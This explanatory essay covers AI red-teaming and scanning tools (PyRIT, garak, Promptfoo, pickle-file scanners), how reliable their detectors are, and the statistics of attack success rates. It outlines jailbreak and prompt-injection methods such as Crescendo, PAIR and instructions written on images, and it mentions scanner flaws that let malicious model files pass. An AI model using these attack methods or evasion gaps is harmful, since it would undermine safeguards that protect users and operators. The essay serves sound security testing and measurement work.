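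According to Microsoft's documentation, testers should be able to swap prompts, targets, converters, attacks and scorers freely. The tester could keep the multi-turn strategy and point it at a bank's chatbot, or keep the shop's assistant and try to get it to promise a refund instead. Some tests need more than one target. To test for prompt injection, PyRIT can save a document in a storage account and then send a request to an assistant that reads files from that account.

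The current version of PyRIT, 1.2.1, combines a command-line scanner, a graphical interface for manual testing and a framework for programmers. Microsoft's *PyRIT* page lists connections to Microsoft's own services and to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

### When one model writes the attack

PyRIT's attack model can write a new message after every refusal, whereas a Metasploit module does not write a new exploit if the first one fails. The toolkit includes several published strategies for this. PAIR repeatedly revises a prompt based on the target's answers, TAP tries several variants and drops the weaker ones, and Crescendo starts with harmless questions and moves gradually towards the objective. Garak's atkgen also uses a second model, but without a particular objective.

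As a result, the name of an attack no longer identifies what the tester sent. Two people who run Crescendo with the same objective may have quite different conversations with the target, whereas two who run the same Metasploit module with the same options send much the same thing. Anyone who wants to report a Crescendo finding therefore needs the saved text. Even resending that text may not reproduce the finding, because if the shop's assistant answers the first message differently, the later messages may no longer make sense.

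A failed attack is also harder to interpret, because the target may be robust or the attack model may be bad at writing attacks. Many models often refuse to write attacks because of their training. Microsoft's red team can use versions of powerful models such as GPT-4 without those limits. Testers elsewhere may have to use a weaker attack model, and the same strategy may not work as well for them. However, a better attack model can improve every strategy at once, without anyone writing new modules.

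PyRIT's clearest gain is speed. Microsoft reports that in one test of a Copilot assistant, its team generated several thousand malicious prompts and scored the replies in hours instead of weeks. Microsoft doesn't report how many of the failures a person later confirmed, so we can't tell from this example how many real failures PyRIT found.

Two years later, *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) claims the same time saving in its subtitle, *From Weeks to Hours*, but over tools such as PyRIT and garak, which a person has to configure. The paper presents an AI agent, available through software from the company Dreadnode, that takes a goal in ordinary language, chooses and combines the attacks, runs them and writes the report.

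### Microsoft's tests of 100 products

Microsoft set up its AI red team in 2018, building on the company's existing security teams. By October 2024, the team had carried out more than 80 operations covering over 100 generative AI products, from bare models to assistants and plugins. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes what the team learned. In 2021, the team worked mainly on application security, but it increasingly tested for harmful content too.

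One of their five case studies involves an ordinary software fault. A video-processing service used an outdated version of FFmpeg, a popular video program, and an attacker could upload a crafted file that made the service reach into the company's internal network. This type of fault has a number in a public list of software weaknesses. Engineers updated FFmpeg and isolated it from the network. The conventions that worked for Heartbleed also worked here, although the product was an AI system.

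Security conventions fit another case study much less well. The team asked an image generator for scenes with people such as a secretary and a boss, without specifying anyone's gender. It generated 50 images for each prompt, and people labelled them by hand. The test had no attacker, and any failure lay in the proportions across the images, since no single picture of a female secretary would count as a fault.

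A third operation tested a model that accepts pictures and text. The model usually refused harmful requests typed as text but often complied when the instructions appeared as words on a picture. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that simple methods like this often work as well as gradient-based attacks, which calculate how each small change to an input would affect the output. Gradient-based attacks take a lot of computation and typically need full access to the model, which users of most commercial systems don't have. This finding counts against part of Counterfit's approach, because the tool was meant to bring academic attack algorithms to security testers.

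PyRIT helped most with running many tests. It generated variations on a prompt, ran long attacks automatically and repeated attempts often enough to estimate how likely a failure was. Its model-based scorers worked well for simple questions, such as whether a reply contained hate speech, but the team needed human experts to judge replies about medicine, cybersecurity and weapons.

People also had to decide what was worth testing and design attacks on whole systems. In one operation, testers extracted private user data by combining handwritten prompt injections with the application's ability to run code. Other judgements depended on empathy or local knowledge. Team members posed as people in distress in long conversations with chatbots to see how they would respond, and the team is working with psychologists and doctors on guidelines for judging the answers. The team also tested Microsoft's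 Phi-3.5 models in Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and English. The safety training was only in English, but refusals carried over surprisingly well to the other languages. Results may differ for languages with less training data.

The same team built PyRIT, and its report does not give separate counts of the failures the tool found and those people found without it, so it is weak evidence of how much the automation contributed. The report is more convincing about the automation's limits, which the team had little reason to exaggerate.

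Bullwinkel and colleagues also explain why a harmful reply differs from an ordinary vulnerability. Testers who find a prompt that works still don't know how often it will work, why it worked or which other prompts would have the same effect. The team therefore recommends repeated rounds of attack and repair, which make attacks harder but don't rule them out. It hopes that prompt injection will eventually resemble the buffer overflow, a memory fault that better programming practice has greatly reduced. That may be too hopeful. Programmers can remove a particular buffer overflow by correcting the code, and some programming languages prevent most of them, but language models have no equivalent yet.

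### Who brought security conventions to AI

Much of the transfer happened through people who applied their existing methods to new targets. Microsoft's red team describes its attacks, where possible, in the terms of ATT&CK, a catalogue of attackers' methods from MITRE, which also runs the CVE list. MITRE and Microsoft had already published a similar catalogue for machine learning, and Counterfit automated attacks from it. *BlackIce* (2025) borrows another security convention by bundling AI testing tools into one ready-to-run package, much as Kali Linux gives security testers an operating system with their usual tools installed.

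Many of the people who first broke chatbots in public did not work in security. Inie and colleagues interviewed 28 of them in December 2022 and January 2023, just after the release of ChatGPT. They included a penetration tester, who breaks into systems with permission, but also an artist, a game designer and someone who handled inventory at a cannabis farm. Most did it for fun. When the researchers asked what they called the activity, six said prompt engineering and only four said red teaming, while others preferred alchemy or spellcasting.

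Even the professionals learned from this group. One said he or she started with a methodical academic framework, but for the next systems did what "literally every Twitter user" had been doing for months. The sample consists of people who shared their results online, so little can be learned from it about attackers who kept quiet. Still, it suggests that the early attacks came largely from hobbyists, while the name and the tools came from the security field. Derczynski, one of the interviewers, began writing garak a few months later.

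The two groups met at DEF CON, the hacker conference. In 2023, its AI Village, an AI security community, organised a public exercise in which visitors attacked models from several developers. Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) note in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* that visitors had limited time and could complete only one task, so they tended to look for failures that were easy to produce. More difficult kinds of attack might get no attention.

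OWASP, a non-profit best known for its list of the ten main security risks in web applications, created a similar list for LLM applications. According to Inie and colleagues, the list's contributors first had to discuss what counts as a vulnerability in an LLM, and then selected ten risks, including prompt injection and the disclosure of sensitive information. A security manager who already checks websites against the web list can easily start using the LLM list too.

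Companies also had a commercial reason to use the language of security. In *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI*, Webster and D'Angelo recall that they founded the testing company Promptfoo in 2024 to help developers test AI applications in general, but soon found that adversarial tests for security and safety were the biggest obstacle to releasing a product, especially in large companies. Such companies already have security departments that approve new software and pay for testing tools. A supplier that presents its product as a security test can therefore sell to a department with an existing budget, while one that offers to measure "model behaviour" may first have to find out which department is responsible for it.

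### "Red teaming" and its critics

The term red team dates from the 1960s, when the US military used it for people who played the Soviet Union in exercises. The blue team played the United States. In computer security, a red team imitates a particular adversary. A bank might ask its red team to reach the payment system by any route a criminal gang could use.

"Red teaming" covers much more in AI than in security. Feffer and colleagues examined six publicly reported exercises and 104 research papers. Some exercises lasted six or seven months before a model's release, while paid members of the public might spend 30 to 50 minutes on a task. Some teams were handpicked experts and others were language models. Inie and colleagues define LLM red teaming as a manual activity, which would exclude most of what PyRIT does. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) describes AI red teaming as a specialised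 form of security red teaming, but one of Inie's interviewees called the manual work "different in spirit".

The vagueness matters when governments rely on the term. The 2023 US executive order on AI, since revoked, mentioned red teaming eight times and required guidelines for it. Feffer and colleagues argue that treating red teaming as the answer to every concern about AI verges on "security theater", meaning measures that reassure people without making them much safer. None of the six exercises led a company to withhold a model. Only half produced published examples of harmful behaviour, and companies had no standard for what to report. It was often unclear whether developers had fixed the problems testers found.

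The absence of a cancelled release proves little, because a company may have dealt with the problems an exercise found before releasing the model. Six public cases also cannot show what companies do privately. The lack of reporting standards is a more serious problem. Unlike OpenSSL's advisory on Heartbleed, a statement that experts "red-teamed" a model may not identify which version they tested.

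Feffer and colleagues also found that 69 of the 104 papers dealt only with harms that people disagree about, such as offensive language. Only 19 dealt solely with harms that almost everyone rejects, such as leaks of private information. But they found that in all six cases, red teaming revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. They propose that companies answer questions about each exercise, including which version the team tested, what resources it had and who is responsible for fixing the problems. PyRIT's memory could supply some of the answers, but outsiders benefit only if the company publishes them.

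### Promptfoo and the independence of testing tools

On 9 March 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it was buying Promptfoo, and Webster and D'Angelo confirmed the agreement on their company's site. Promptfoo's users write a configuration file that describes an application, a set of test cases and the criteria for passing. The tool runs the tests on a developer's computer or automatically whenever the application changes.

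Promptfoo's founders report that more than 350,000 developers have used the tool, as have teams at over a quarter of Fortune 500 companies. The Next Web's *The open-source AI red-teaming tool used by Fortune 500 companies* gives much lower figures of just over 125,000 developers and 30 Fortune 500 companies. OpenAI and Promptfoo did not disclose the acquisition price. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI to Acquire AI Security Startup Promptfoo* cites a valuation of $86 million after an investment round in July 2025.

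OpenAI plans to build Promptfoo's technology into Frontier, its platform for companies that run AI agents. It also promises to continue the open-source project, and Promptfoo's founders promise to keep supporting models from many suppliers. In June, OpenAI (2026) announced that it was winding down Evals, its own testing product, and recommended that users move to Promptfoo.

Microsoft had taken a similar step with PyRIT. Its *Introducing AI Red Teaming Agent* (2025) describes how the company built the tool into Azure AI Foundry, its cloud service for developing AI applications. With garak at NVIDIA, three well-known open-source testing tools now belong to companies with a large commercial interest in AI. In conventional security testing, there is more separation between the testers and the makers of the software. For example, Tenable tests for Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, but does not make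 OpenSSL itself.

Anyone can read Promptfoo's code, so OpenAI could not easily weaken its public tests in secret. OpenAI is more likely to influence priorities and default settings, such as which attacks the developers add first or which model scores the answers. *OpenAI Buys Promptfoo*, from the newsletter of the software company TinyFish, argues that neutrality was the tool's main attraction. It reports that the default grader for red-team tests already ran on OpenAI's GPT-5 and that nobody had announced a formal separation between the open-source project and OpenAI's commercial platform. Users could copy the code and continue without OpenAI, but they would need people to maintain it.

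One argument for the purchase is that Webster and D'Angelo expect access to OpenAI's models and infrastructure to help them catch faults earlier. Another is that PyRIT has belonged to a supplier from the beginning and still works with competitors' models.

The importance of a testing tool's independence depends on how the results are used. For a developer looking for faults in its own application, it matters little if OpenAI owns the tool, since finding a fault is useful either way. A buyer comparing OpenAI's model with a rival's has more reason to worry about who owns the tool. That buyer can publish the configuration, repeat the tests with a different tool, and have another supplier's model score the same answers.

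## How far a scan result can be trusted

The attack success rate in a scan report depends on how accurately the scanner's detectors classify the target's answers. *Insights and Current Gaps in Open-Source LLM Vulnerability Scanners* (Brokman, Hofman and colleagues, 2024) checked this for garak, PyRIT, Giskard and Meta's CyberSecEval. Giskard, made by a company of the same name, can tailor attacks to a description of the application, and CyberSecEval mainly tests whether a model writes insecure code. The researchers, who work at Fujitsu, ran the tools against Llama 3, Command R, Mistral Small and GPT-4o. They then read 1,045 attacks and responses, labelled each attack as successful or not, and compared their labels with the scanners' verdicts.

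All four tools made many mistakes. In the worst case, garak reported that 23 percent of one group of attacks had succeeded against Command R, with a margin of error of 26 percentage points. Brokman and colleagues equate that margin with a 37 percent error rate in detecting successful attacks. Most of garak's other margins were between 10 and 19 points. PyRIT, which used language models to score the attacks, was the most reliable on average, but one of its multi-turn tests reported a 9 percent success rate with a margin of 23 points.

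Some of the mistakes were trivial. A garak detector searched for "ANTI-DAN:" and missed an answer that began with "ANTI-DAN" without the colon. Another tool's rule treated the word "unethical" as a sign of refusal, although the model had used it while offering to write unethical content. Detectors based on language models made stranger errors. Giskard applied a made-up requirement that the assistant give users a way to report problems, and then marked a plain refusal to help with hacking as a failure.

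These results are for software from the second half of 2024, when garak was at version 0.9. They probably understate those versions' errors, because the researchers left out any response whose success was unclear.

### Later checks of detectors and judges

*When Scanners Lie* (Erez, Hofman and colleagues, 2026), by two members of the Fujitsu team and new colleagues, compared how different detectors score the same answers to garak's attacks. The researchers ran 25 of the attack categories in garak 0.13.2 against three models and collected about 23,000 answers. Garak's default detectors, which mostly search for words and patterns, scored every answer. So did an LLM judge, a language model that reads an answer and decides whether the attack worked. The two methods disagreed on more than 5 percent of the answers in 22 categories, including six where they disagreed on more than half.

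Another model, GPT-5.2, served as the referee for those 22 categories. The default detectors agreed with it on 72 percent of the answers, and the judge, Grok 4.1, on 89 percent. These are averages, and agreement varied widely between categories.

| garak category | Default detector agrees with referee | LLM judge agrees with referee |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading claims | 2.0% | 93.7% |
| Malware generation | 20.7% | 95.3% |
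| "Do anything now" | 65.7% | 92.3% |
| Encoded prompts | 71.7% | 73.7% |
| Replay of training data | 88.0% | 79.0% |
| Antivirus and spam strings | 100.0% | 97.8% |

On misleading claims, garak's detector agreed with the referee, GPT-5.2, only 2 percent of the time. A coin toss would agree about half the time, so the two seem to have applied nearly opposite criteria. At the other end of the table, searching for an exact string such as EICAR requires no judgement. GPT-5.2 also makes mistakes. One of the researchers labelled 200 answers by hand and agreed with it on 93 percent of them.

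Better detection doesn't have to cost much. Replacing every default detector with the judge added $5.25 to a scan that cost about $15, and replacing only the few worst ones raised accuracy from 72 to 82 percent for 15 cents. garak's developers have begun to measure their detectors against labelled examples, and an evaluation dated January 2026 covers 38 detectors.

An LLM judge that does well in one test may do badly in the next. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports that judges fell to near chance when the attacks or target models differed from those in the judges' validation tests. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) had five judges from different suppliers review 6,840 apparent jailbreaks of Anthropic's models that a first scorer had flagged. GPT-6 Astra Pro rated 66.5 percent of them harmful, while Gemini 3.8 Flash rated 20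 percent harmful. Franco counted a jailbreak only if at least four judges agreed. Under that rule, the panel upheld between 15.5 and 93.8 percent of the flagged cases, depending on the attack and the target. The panel never saw answers that the first scorer had passed, so it could remove false alarms but could not find jailbreaks that the scorer had missed.

Some of this disagreement is about what counts as harm. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, reviewed 76 papers on red teaming and found that only five developed their own definition of harm, while 23 gave none. In their experiment, Llama 3 answered a request for fake news with an absurd story about pirates who demand a victim's underwear. Two automated evaluators flagged the story for violence, and two others treated it as parody. Which evaluators were right depends on whether the test is meant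 to measure obeying the request or causing harm.

### 65 hits, of which 16 are real

A detector can classify most outputs correctly and still produce mostly false hits. Suppose a probe yields 1,000 outputs, of which 20, or 2 percent, are true failures. If the detector catches 80 percent of the failures and wrongly flags 5 percent of the other outputs, the scanner reports 65 hits, of which 16 are real and 49 are false. The reported attack success rate is 6.5 percent, more than three times the true rate.

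Most of the hits are false alarms because harmless outputs outnumber failures by 49 to 1. *Agentic Security* (2026) describes a test in which the tool reported many jailbreaks, but most were refusals that quoted the harmful phrase. It estimates that common pattern-matching detectors catch about 90 percent of successful attacks against modern models but wrongly flag about 30 percent of harmless answers. With the same 1,000 outputs, such a detector would report 312 hits, and only 18 would be real failures.

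This problem gets worse as models improve. Franco confirmed harmful answers in fewer than 2 of every 1,000 attempts when the attacks used fixed templates, such as encoded requests. If the true rate is 2 in 1,000, the detector in the first example would still report about 50 hits, of which only one or two would be real failures.

Errors can also cancel out in the failure rate. In the experiment by Wan and colleagues, one researcher read 1,040 answers and found 48 failures, or 4.6 percent. OpenAI's moderation classifier flagged 58 answers, or 5.6 percent, but only 13 of them were among the researcher's 48. The classifier had missed 35 failures and flagged 45 answers that the researcher considered harmless. Comparing only the rates would suggest that the classifier worked well, but a developer who tried to fix the flagged answers would mostly be working on the wrong ones.

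Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give the general relation. If *t* is the true rate, *c* the share of failures that the detector catches and *f* the share of harmless answers that it wrongly flags, the expected reported rate *r* is

*r* = *c* × *t* + *f* × (1 − *t*)

The first example gives 0.80 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.98 = 0.065. A tester who knows *c* and *f* can rearrange the formula to estimate the true rate:

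*t* = (*r* − *f*) / (*c* − *f*)

This gives the correct 2 percent, but when failures are rare, a small error in *f* changes the result substantially. If *f* were 4 percent instead of 5, the same 65 hits would imply a true rate of 3.3 percent, and if it were 6 percent, a rate of 0.7 percent. Estimating *f* to within one percentage point would require labeling nearly 2,000 harmless answers. Reading the 65 hits is much less work and also shows which are real failures, although it doesn't reveal the failures that the detector missed.

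Using the same detector on two models can still give an unfair comparison, because *c* and *f* can differ between them. Chouldechova and colleagues describe two systems that both fail half the time, and a judge that is 80 percent accurate on each. If the judge catches 76 percent of the first system's failures and wrongly flags 16 percent of its harmless answers, while the rates for the second system are 90 and 30 percent, the reported failure rates will be 46 and 60 percent. In a real test of Claude 2.1, researchers noticed that their judges often misclassified one of its safe behaviours as harmful, an error that was rare with other models.

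Wan and colleagues found that the choice of evaluator could reverse a ranking. Their human labels showed little difference between Llama 2 and Llama 3. One classifier missed many fake news stories from Llama 3 and so made Llama 2 look more vulnerable, while OpenAI's classifier made Llama 3 look more vulnerable by flagging refusals that mentioned bombs. Large differences depended less on the evaluator. All eight evaluators scored a second attack, which alters the model itself so that it refuses less, as far more successful than the first.

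### Why the same prompt can get different answers

Even with a perfect detector, scan results would differ from run to run because sampling makes the target model's answers vary. Setting the temperature to zero removes most, but not all, of this variation.

Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) shows how much a model's answers can still vary at temperature zero. Its author, Horace He, sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to an open model, Qwen3-235B, at that setting and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses began with the same 102 tokens, which included Feynman's date of birth. Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City".

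The cause is rounding, which depends on the order of additions. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. Adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If the computer adds the two 4s first, it then adds 8 to 1,000 and gets 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. A server handles several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch can affect the order in which it adds numbers. The answer to one request can therefore depend on how many other people are using the server at that moment, which a tester can't control on a supplier's service.

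Horace He's team rewrote the relevant routines so that the order of additions no longer depended on the batch, and all 1,000 answers were identical. In one speed test, the improved version took 42 seconds for work that normally took 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of 34 percent for its own version. That version can also repeat an answer at higher temperatures if the tester fixes the random seed.

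Testers who run a model on their own server can replay a particular failure exactly, which helps them study it. But replaying one answer doesn't show how often a user would encounter the failure. If the application runs at a temperature of 0.8, a scan at temperature zero mainly tests the most likely answer and can miss a failure that occurs once in fifty runs. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) therefore uses repeated samples at 0.8, the default in Ollama, a program for running models locally.

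### How many attempts are enough

If one attempt succeeds with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, all *k* attempts fail with probability (1 − *p*)ᵏ. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

With *p* at 1 percent, this gives 1 percent for one attempt, nearly 10 percent for ten and 63 percent for a hundred.

The same reasoning limits what a tester can conclude from a scan without hits. The usual 95 percent upper bound on an attack's success rate is the rate at which *n* attempts would all fail 5 percent of the time, which is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). For ten attempts the bound is 26 percent, so an attack that works one time in four could still have produced the clean result.

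| Attempts | Chance of at least one success if *p* = 1% | 95% upper bound on *p* if there are no hits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 95% |
| 3 | 3% | 63% |
| 10 | 10% | 26% |
| 100 | 63% | 3% |
| 300 | 95% | 1% |

Many scans use few repeats. *Weakest Link in the Chain* (2025), which compares models with and without step-by-step reasoning, used garak to sample each probe three times per model. Garak currently defaults to five attempts per prompt. If none of the five produces a hit, the 95 percent upper confidence bound on that prompt's true hit rate is still 45 percent.

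The number of attempts also matters when researchers compare attacks. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a paper that reported an 89 percent success rate for its own method and 31 percent for an older one. The new method was judged on the best of 392 answers to each request, whereas the older one was judged on a single answer. An attack that works 1 percent of the time would have a 98 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 392 attempts. When Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 unaltered requests to Llama 2 fifty times each, at a high temperature, they got at least one harmful answer to 83 percent of them. The best jailbreak in an earlier study had reached 88 percent on the same model, though with a different judge. The 83 percent is partly due to the requests, since some, such as one for tips on using adult dating apps, were hardly harmful.

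The formulas above assume that every attempt has the same chance of success, which is rarely true of a scan with many prompts. Suppose 100 prompts have an average success rate of 1 percent. If each prompt works 1 percent of the time, about 63 of them will have worked at least once after 100 attempts each. But the average is also 1 percent if ten prompts work 10 percent of the time and the other ninety never do. Then only ten will have worked after 100 attempts each, and more attempts won't add any. But an attacker who finds one of those ten can expect to succeed about once in every ten tries.

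A clean scan has the same ambiguity. If a tester sends 300 different prompts once each and gets no hits, the 1 percent bound applies to the average hit rate across prompts of that kind, and any single prompt could still work often. If the tester sends one prompt 300 times, the bound applies only to that prompt. Neither result covers new prompts that attackers write later.

In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) try to allow for these differences by fitting a beta distribution to the success rates of individual requests. In their model, the share of requests that have not yet succeeded shrinks by a factor of about (*n*/*N*)^α when the number of attempts rises from *n* to *N*, and α is small when many requests are very hard. If 60 percent of requests succeed within 100 attempts and α is 0.4, about 84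 percent should succeed within 1,000. The method forecast success rates at 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.7 percentage points, compared with 12 for the baseline. The researchers also found that one attack was weaker than another with a single attempt but stronger by the fifteenth, so a ranking based on single attempts can mislead.

Forecasts of this kind still depend on the choice of curve. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) found that some requests succeeded almost every time and many never succeeded in 100 attempts, a pattern that one beta curve can't represent. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) uses a different distribution and disputes the simple growth law reported in earlier work. A tester who needs to know the results of 1,000 attempts should, if possible, make that many on at least some of the prompts.

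### Did the fix work?

Suppose a role-play jailbreak succeeds in 8 of 100 attempts, then in 3 of 100 after the developer trains the model further. This drop of more than half doesn't establish an improvement.

Of the 200 attempts, 11 succeeded, 8 before the training and 3 after. If the training had made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 21 percent of the time, according to Fisher's exact test. Researchers usually want that figure to be below 5 percent before they treat a difference as real. The results don't show that the fix failed either, because they are compatible with anything from an increase in the success rate of about 2 percentage points to a decrease of about 12.

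More attempts would make a real drop easier to detect. With 24 successes in 300 attempts before the fix and 9 in 300 after, the rates are the same as in the first example, but the test gives a p-value of about 1 percent. To have a four-in-five chance of detecting a true fall from 8 to 3 percent, a tester needs roughly 350 attempts on each side. The attempts should also cover enough different prompts. Five attempts at each of 20 prompts make 100 answers, but if all the successes come from two prompts, so does the evidence that the fix worked.

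A full scan has the opposite problem, because it makes so many comparisons that some will look significant by chance. If a team runs 190 probes before and after an update that changed nothing, and applies the 5 percent standard to each, it should expect up to nine or ten false findings. Statisticians correct for this by setting a stricter standard for many tests. In the study by Wan and colleagues, the difference found by the classifier that rated Llama 2 as more vulnerable met the 5 percent standard by itself but not after such a correction.

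The fix can also change how often the detector is wrong. For example, OpenAI's classifier flagged refusals that mentioned bombs. If further training taught a model to refuse without repeating the request, the number of hits would fall even though the model had been refusing all along. The team therefore needs people to read a sample of answers from before and after the fix. It should also test new wordings of the attack and some harmless requests, since a model that refuses everything would pass the original test.

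### Network scans make mistakes too

One could object that these standards are unfair, because security teams have long relied on imperfect scans. Nmap's results depend on where the tester scans from, and the scanner in the Heartbleed survey missed some vulnerable servers. Conventional checks of program code also err. CyberSecEval uses ordinary analysis tools and hand-written rules to look for insecure code, and Brokman and colleagues put its margin of error for this task at 18 to 20 percentage points.

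Errors alone don't make a scan useless, as the objection says. But an engineer can settle a disagreement between two network scans about Heartbleed by checking the server's copy of OpenSSL. If two detectors disagree about the pirate story, there is no code to inspect, and careful readers may disagree too. Some language model tests do have a definite answer, such as whether the output contains the EICAR string, and these are much closer to a network scan.

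Repeating a test also achieves something different for a language model than for a server. A Heartbleed scan may time out once and work the next time, but the server is either vulnerable or patched throughout, so repeated scans can settle which. Repeating a jailbreak attempt gives a better estimate of how often it works. One confirmed success proves that the jailbreak can work, but any number of unsuccessful attempts would still not rule it out.

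### What a usable scan report states

Chouldechova and colleagues want testers to define what they are measuring and to publish the detector's error rates for each target and each attack. Wan and colleagues add that a study should give the judge's prompt, the model version and the cut-off for a hit. The cut-off matters because they applied two to the same set of scores, which ran from 1 to 5, and got success rates of 4.6 and 1.3 percent. Together with the statistical problems above, these recommendations mean that a usable report contains at least the following:

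- the exact target, including the model version, system prompt, temperature, any filters and the date of the scan
- what counts as a failure in this application
- the number and source of the prompts, the attempts per prompt and the rule for combining them into one result
- the version of the scanner and, if scores are relative to other models, which models those were
- the detector, its settings and its measured errors on this target's answers, including answers it did not flag
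- the raw counts for each prompt, with a range that allows for chance
- the number of empty answers.

Empty answers can change a comparison between models. Franco found that one attack succeeded in 8.5 percent of attempts against Opus 4.8 and 5.0 percent against Fable 5. But Fable 5 gave empty answers much more often, and among attempts that received an answer, the rates were 10.1 percent for Opus 4.8 and 9.7 percent for Fable 5. An empty answer may be a good outcome for safety, but it doesn't show how the model behaves when it does reply.

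Such a report on a shop's assistant could be short. It might define a failure as promising a refund and state that the team sent 60 prompts five times each, at the temperature setting customers get. The detector flagged 21 of the 300 answers, and two employees read all 21 and confirmed 12 as failures. They also read 100 of the 279 unflagged answers, chosen at random, and found no failures, so the detector could have missed about six. The failure rate in this scan was therefore between 4 and 6 percent. All 12 confirmed failures came from three prompts, so a customer who used one of those three would get a refund promise about four times out of five.

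## Scanners for model files, AI servers and agent skills

The statistical problems with tests like garak's arise because the model's answers vary from run to run. But a language model is also a file that people download and a program that runs on a server, and it may load add-ons that strangers wrote. Files and version numbers stay the same from one scan to the next, so the conventions of software security should fit them best.

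### Why loading a model can run code

A trained model consists mostly of a large set of numbers. Programmers who use Python, the usual language for machine learning, have long saved these numbers in pickle, Python's built-in format. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding Python objects, and Python follows them when it loads the file. Some instructions import a function and call it. This lets pickle restore almost any object, but the function could also delete files or send passwords to a stranger. It runs while the model is loading, before anyone uses the model.

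PyTorch, a popular library for training models, uses pickle by default. JFrog, which sells software security tools, counts more than 200,000 public PyTorch models on Hugging Face, the largest online collection of AI models, in *PyTorch Users at Risk* (2025).

The safetensors format removes the problem because its files hold only the numbers and a description of how they are arranged, with no instructions for the loading program to execute. In *Open-Sourcing ModelAudit*, Chhabria, a security engineer at Promptfoo, recommends the format to anyone who can use it, but also cites research from 2025 in which about 45 percent of popular Hugging Face models still used pickle. PyTorch also has a restricted loader that rejects calls to functions outside an approved set. But some legitimate models need other functions, and *PickleBall* (2025) found that 219 of 1,426 repositories with pickled models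 contained models this loader rejects. Many users therefore still have to decide whether to trust a pickle file.

### How picklescan and ModelScan read a file

Matthieu Maitre wrote picklescan, which reads a pickle file's instructions without running them. It lists the functions the file would import and compares them with a blocklist of dangerous ones. In one demonstration, it reports that a model file imports eval, a Python function that runs text as code. According to PyPI's *Security scanner detecting Python Pickle files performing suspicious actions*, picklescan ends with a status code modelled on those of the antivirus program ClamAV: 0 if it found no malware, 1 if it found some and 2 if the scan failed. A company can use these codes to reject flagged files automatically. Hugging Face runs picklescan on the models people upload.

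Protect AI's ModelScan builds on Maitre's work and also covers formats from TensorFlow and Keras, two other machine learning libraries. *ModelScan* explains that the tool reads a file's bytes and looks for unsafe code without loading the model. It rates each finding's severity from low to critical. Protect AI advises users to ask the model's author about any finding, because some authors include code for good reasons.

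Neither tool prompts the model, so the same version of a scanner, with the same settings, should give the same result for the same file every time.

### Flaws in the scanners

These scanners have had many flaws, most of which let a malicious file pass as safe. Chhabria counted more than 60 published security advisories for picklescan as of March 2026. Fickling, a similar tool from the security company Trail of Bits, had 12. The table lists some of the advisories that have CVE numbers.

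| CVE record | Scanner | Finder | Fixed in version |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-1944 | picklescan | Sonatype | 0.0.23 |
| CVE-2025-10155, -10156 and -10157 | picklescan | JFrog | 0.0.31 |
| CVE-2026-22609 | Fickling | Promptfoo | 0.1.7 |
| CVE-2026-53873 | picklescan | Promptfoo | 1.0.4 |

CVE-2025-10155 went through the same stages as Heartbleed, but with less confusion. JFrog traced the fault to one function in picklescan's code and reported it privately, along with two other faults, on 29 June 2025. Maitre fixed all three on 2 September. MITRE's *CVE-2025-10155* (2025), published on 17 September, lists every version up to 0.0.30 as affected and 0.0.31 as unaffected.

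Anyone with a test file that the old version of the scanner wrongly passed can check the fix by scanning the file once with the new version. By contrast, a developer may need hundreds of attempts to find out whether further training has weakened a jailbreak. Promptfoo publishes its demonstrations as test cases, so maintainers can also check that an old fault has not returned. After installing the patch, a company still has to rescan the models it accepted earlier.

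OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1788* describes a flaw that let malicious files past picklescan, ModelScan and Hugging Face's online scan. The advisory points to a single line of picklescan's code, which the maintainers corrected in version 0.0.27. Running two scanners gives less protection than it seems to if one has inherited the other's flaws.

Assigning CVE numbers and severity scores went less smoothly than the repairs. Promptfoo published its advisory for the last flaw in the table on 3 March 2026, but OSV's *CVE-2026-53873* (2026) dates the CVE record from 17 June. A security team that looked up flaws only by CVE number could have missed it for more than three months. The severity scores also depend on how much of the damage an analyst attributes to the scanner. GitLab gives CVE-2025-1944 a 6.5, with only limited damage to the system. CVE-2026-53873 has a 9.3, on the assumption that the malicious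 code runs and takes over the computer. Part of the gap comes from different versions of CVSS. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-10155* (2025), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, gives the same flaw 9.3 under version 4 and 7.8 under version 3.

### Blocklists, false alarms and unfinished scans

Each patch fixes a specific fault, but a blocklist can always have another gap, and an attacker needs only one dangerous function that nobody has listed. CVE-2026-53873 was a missing entry of this kind. An allowlist instead accepts known safe functions and rejects the rest. Trail of Bits' *Fickling’s new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025) describes one that Fickling can enforce when a program loads a file. JFrog objects that strict allowlists delay projects and tempt developers to switch the protection off, and argues for a blocklist that a research team keeps up to date. JFrog sells such a service, but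 PyTorch's restricted loader does reject some models, which gives the objection some support.

Blocklists don't avoid false alarms either. *DITTO* (2026), which presents a competing scanner, reports that picklescan flagged 177 of 706 harmless models, or 25 percent.

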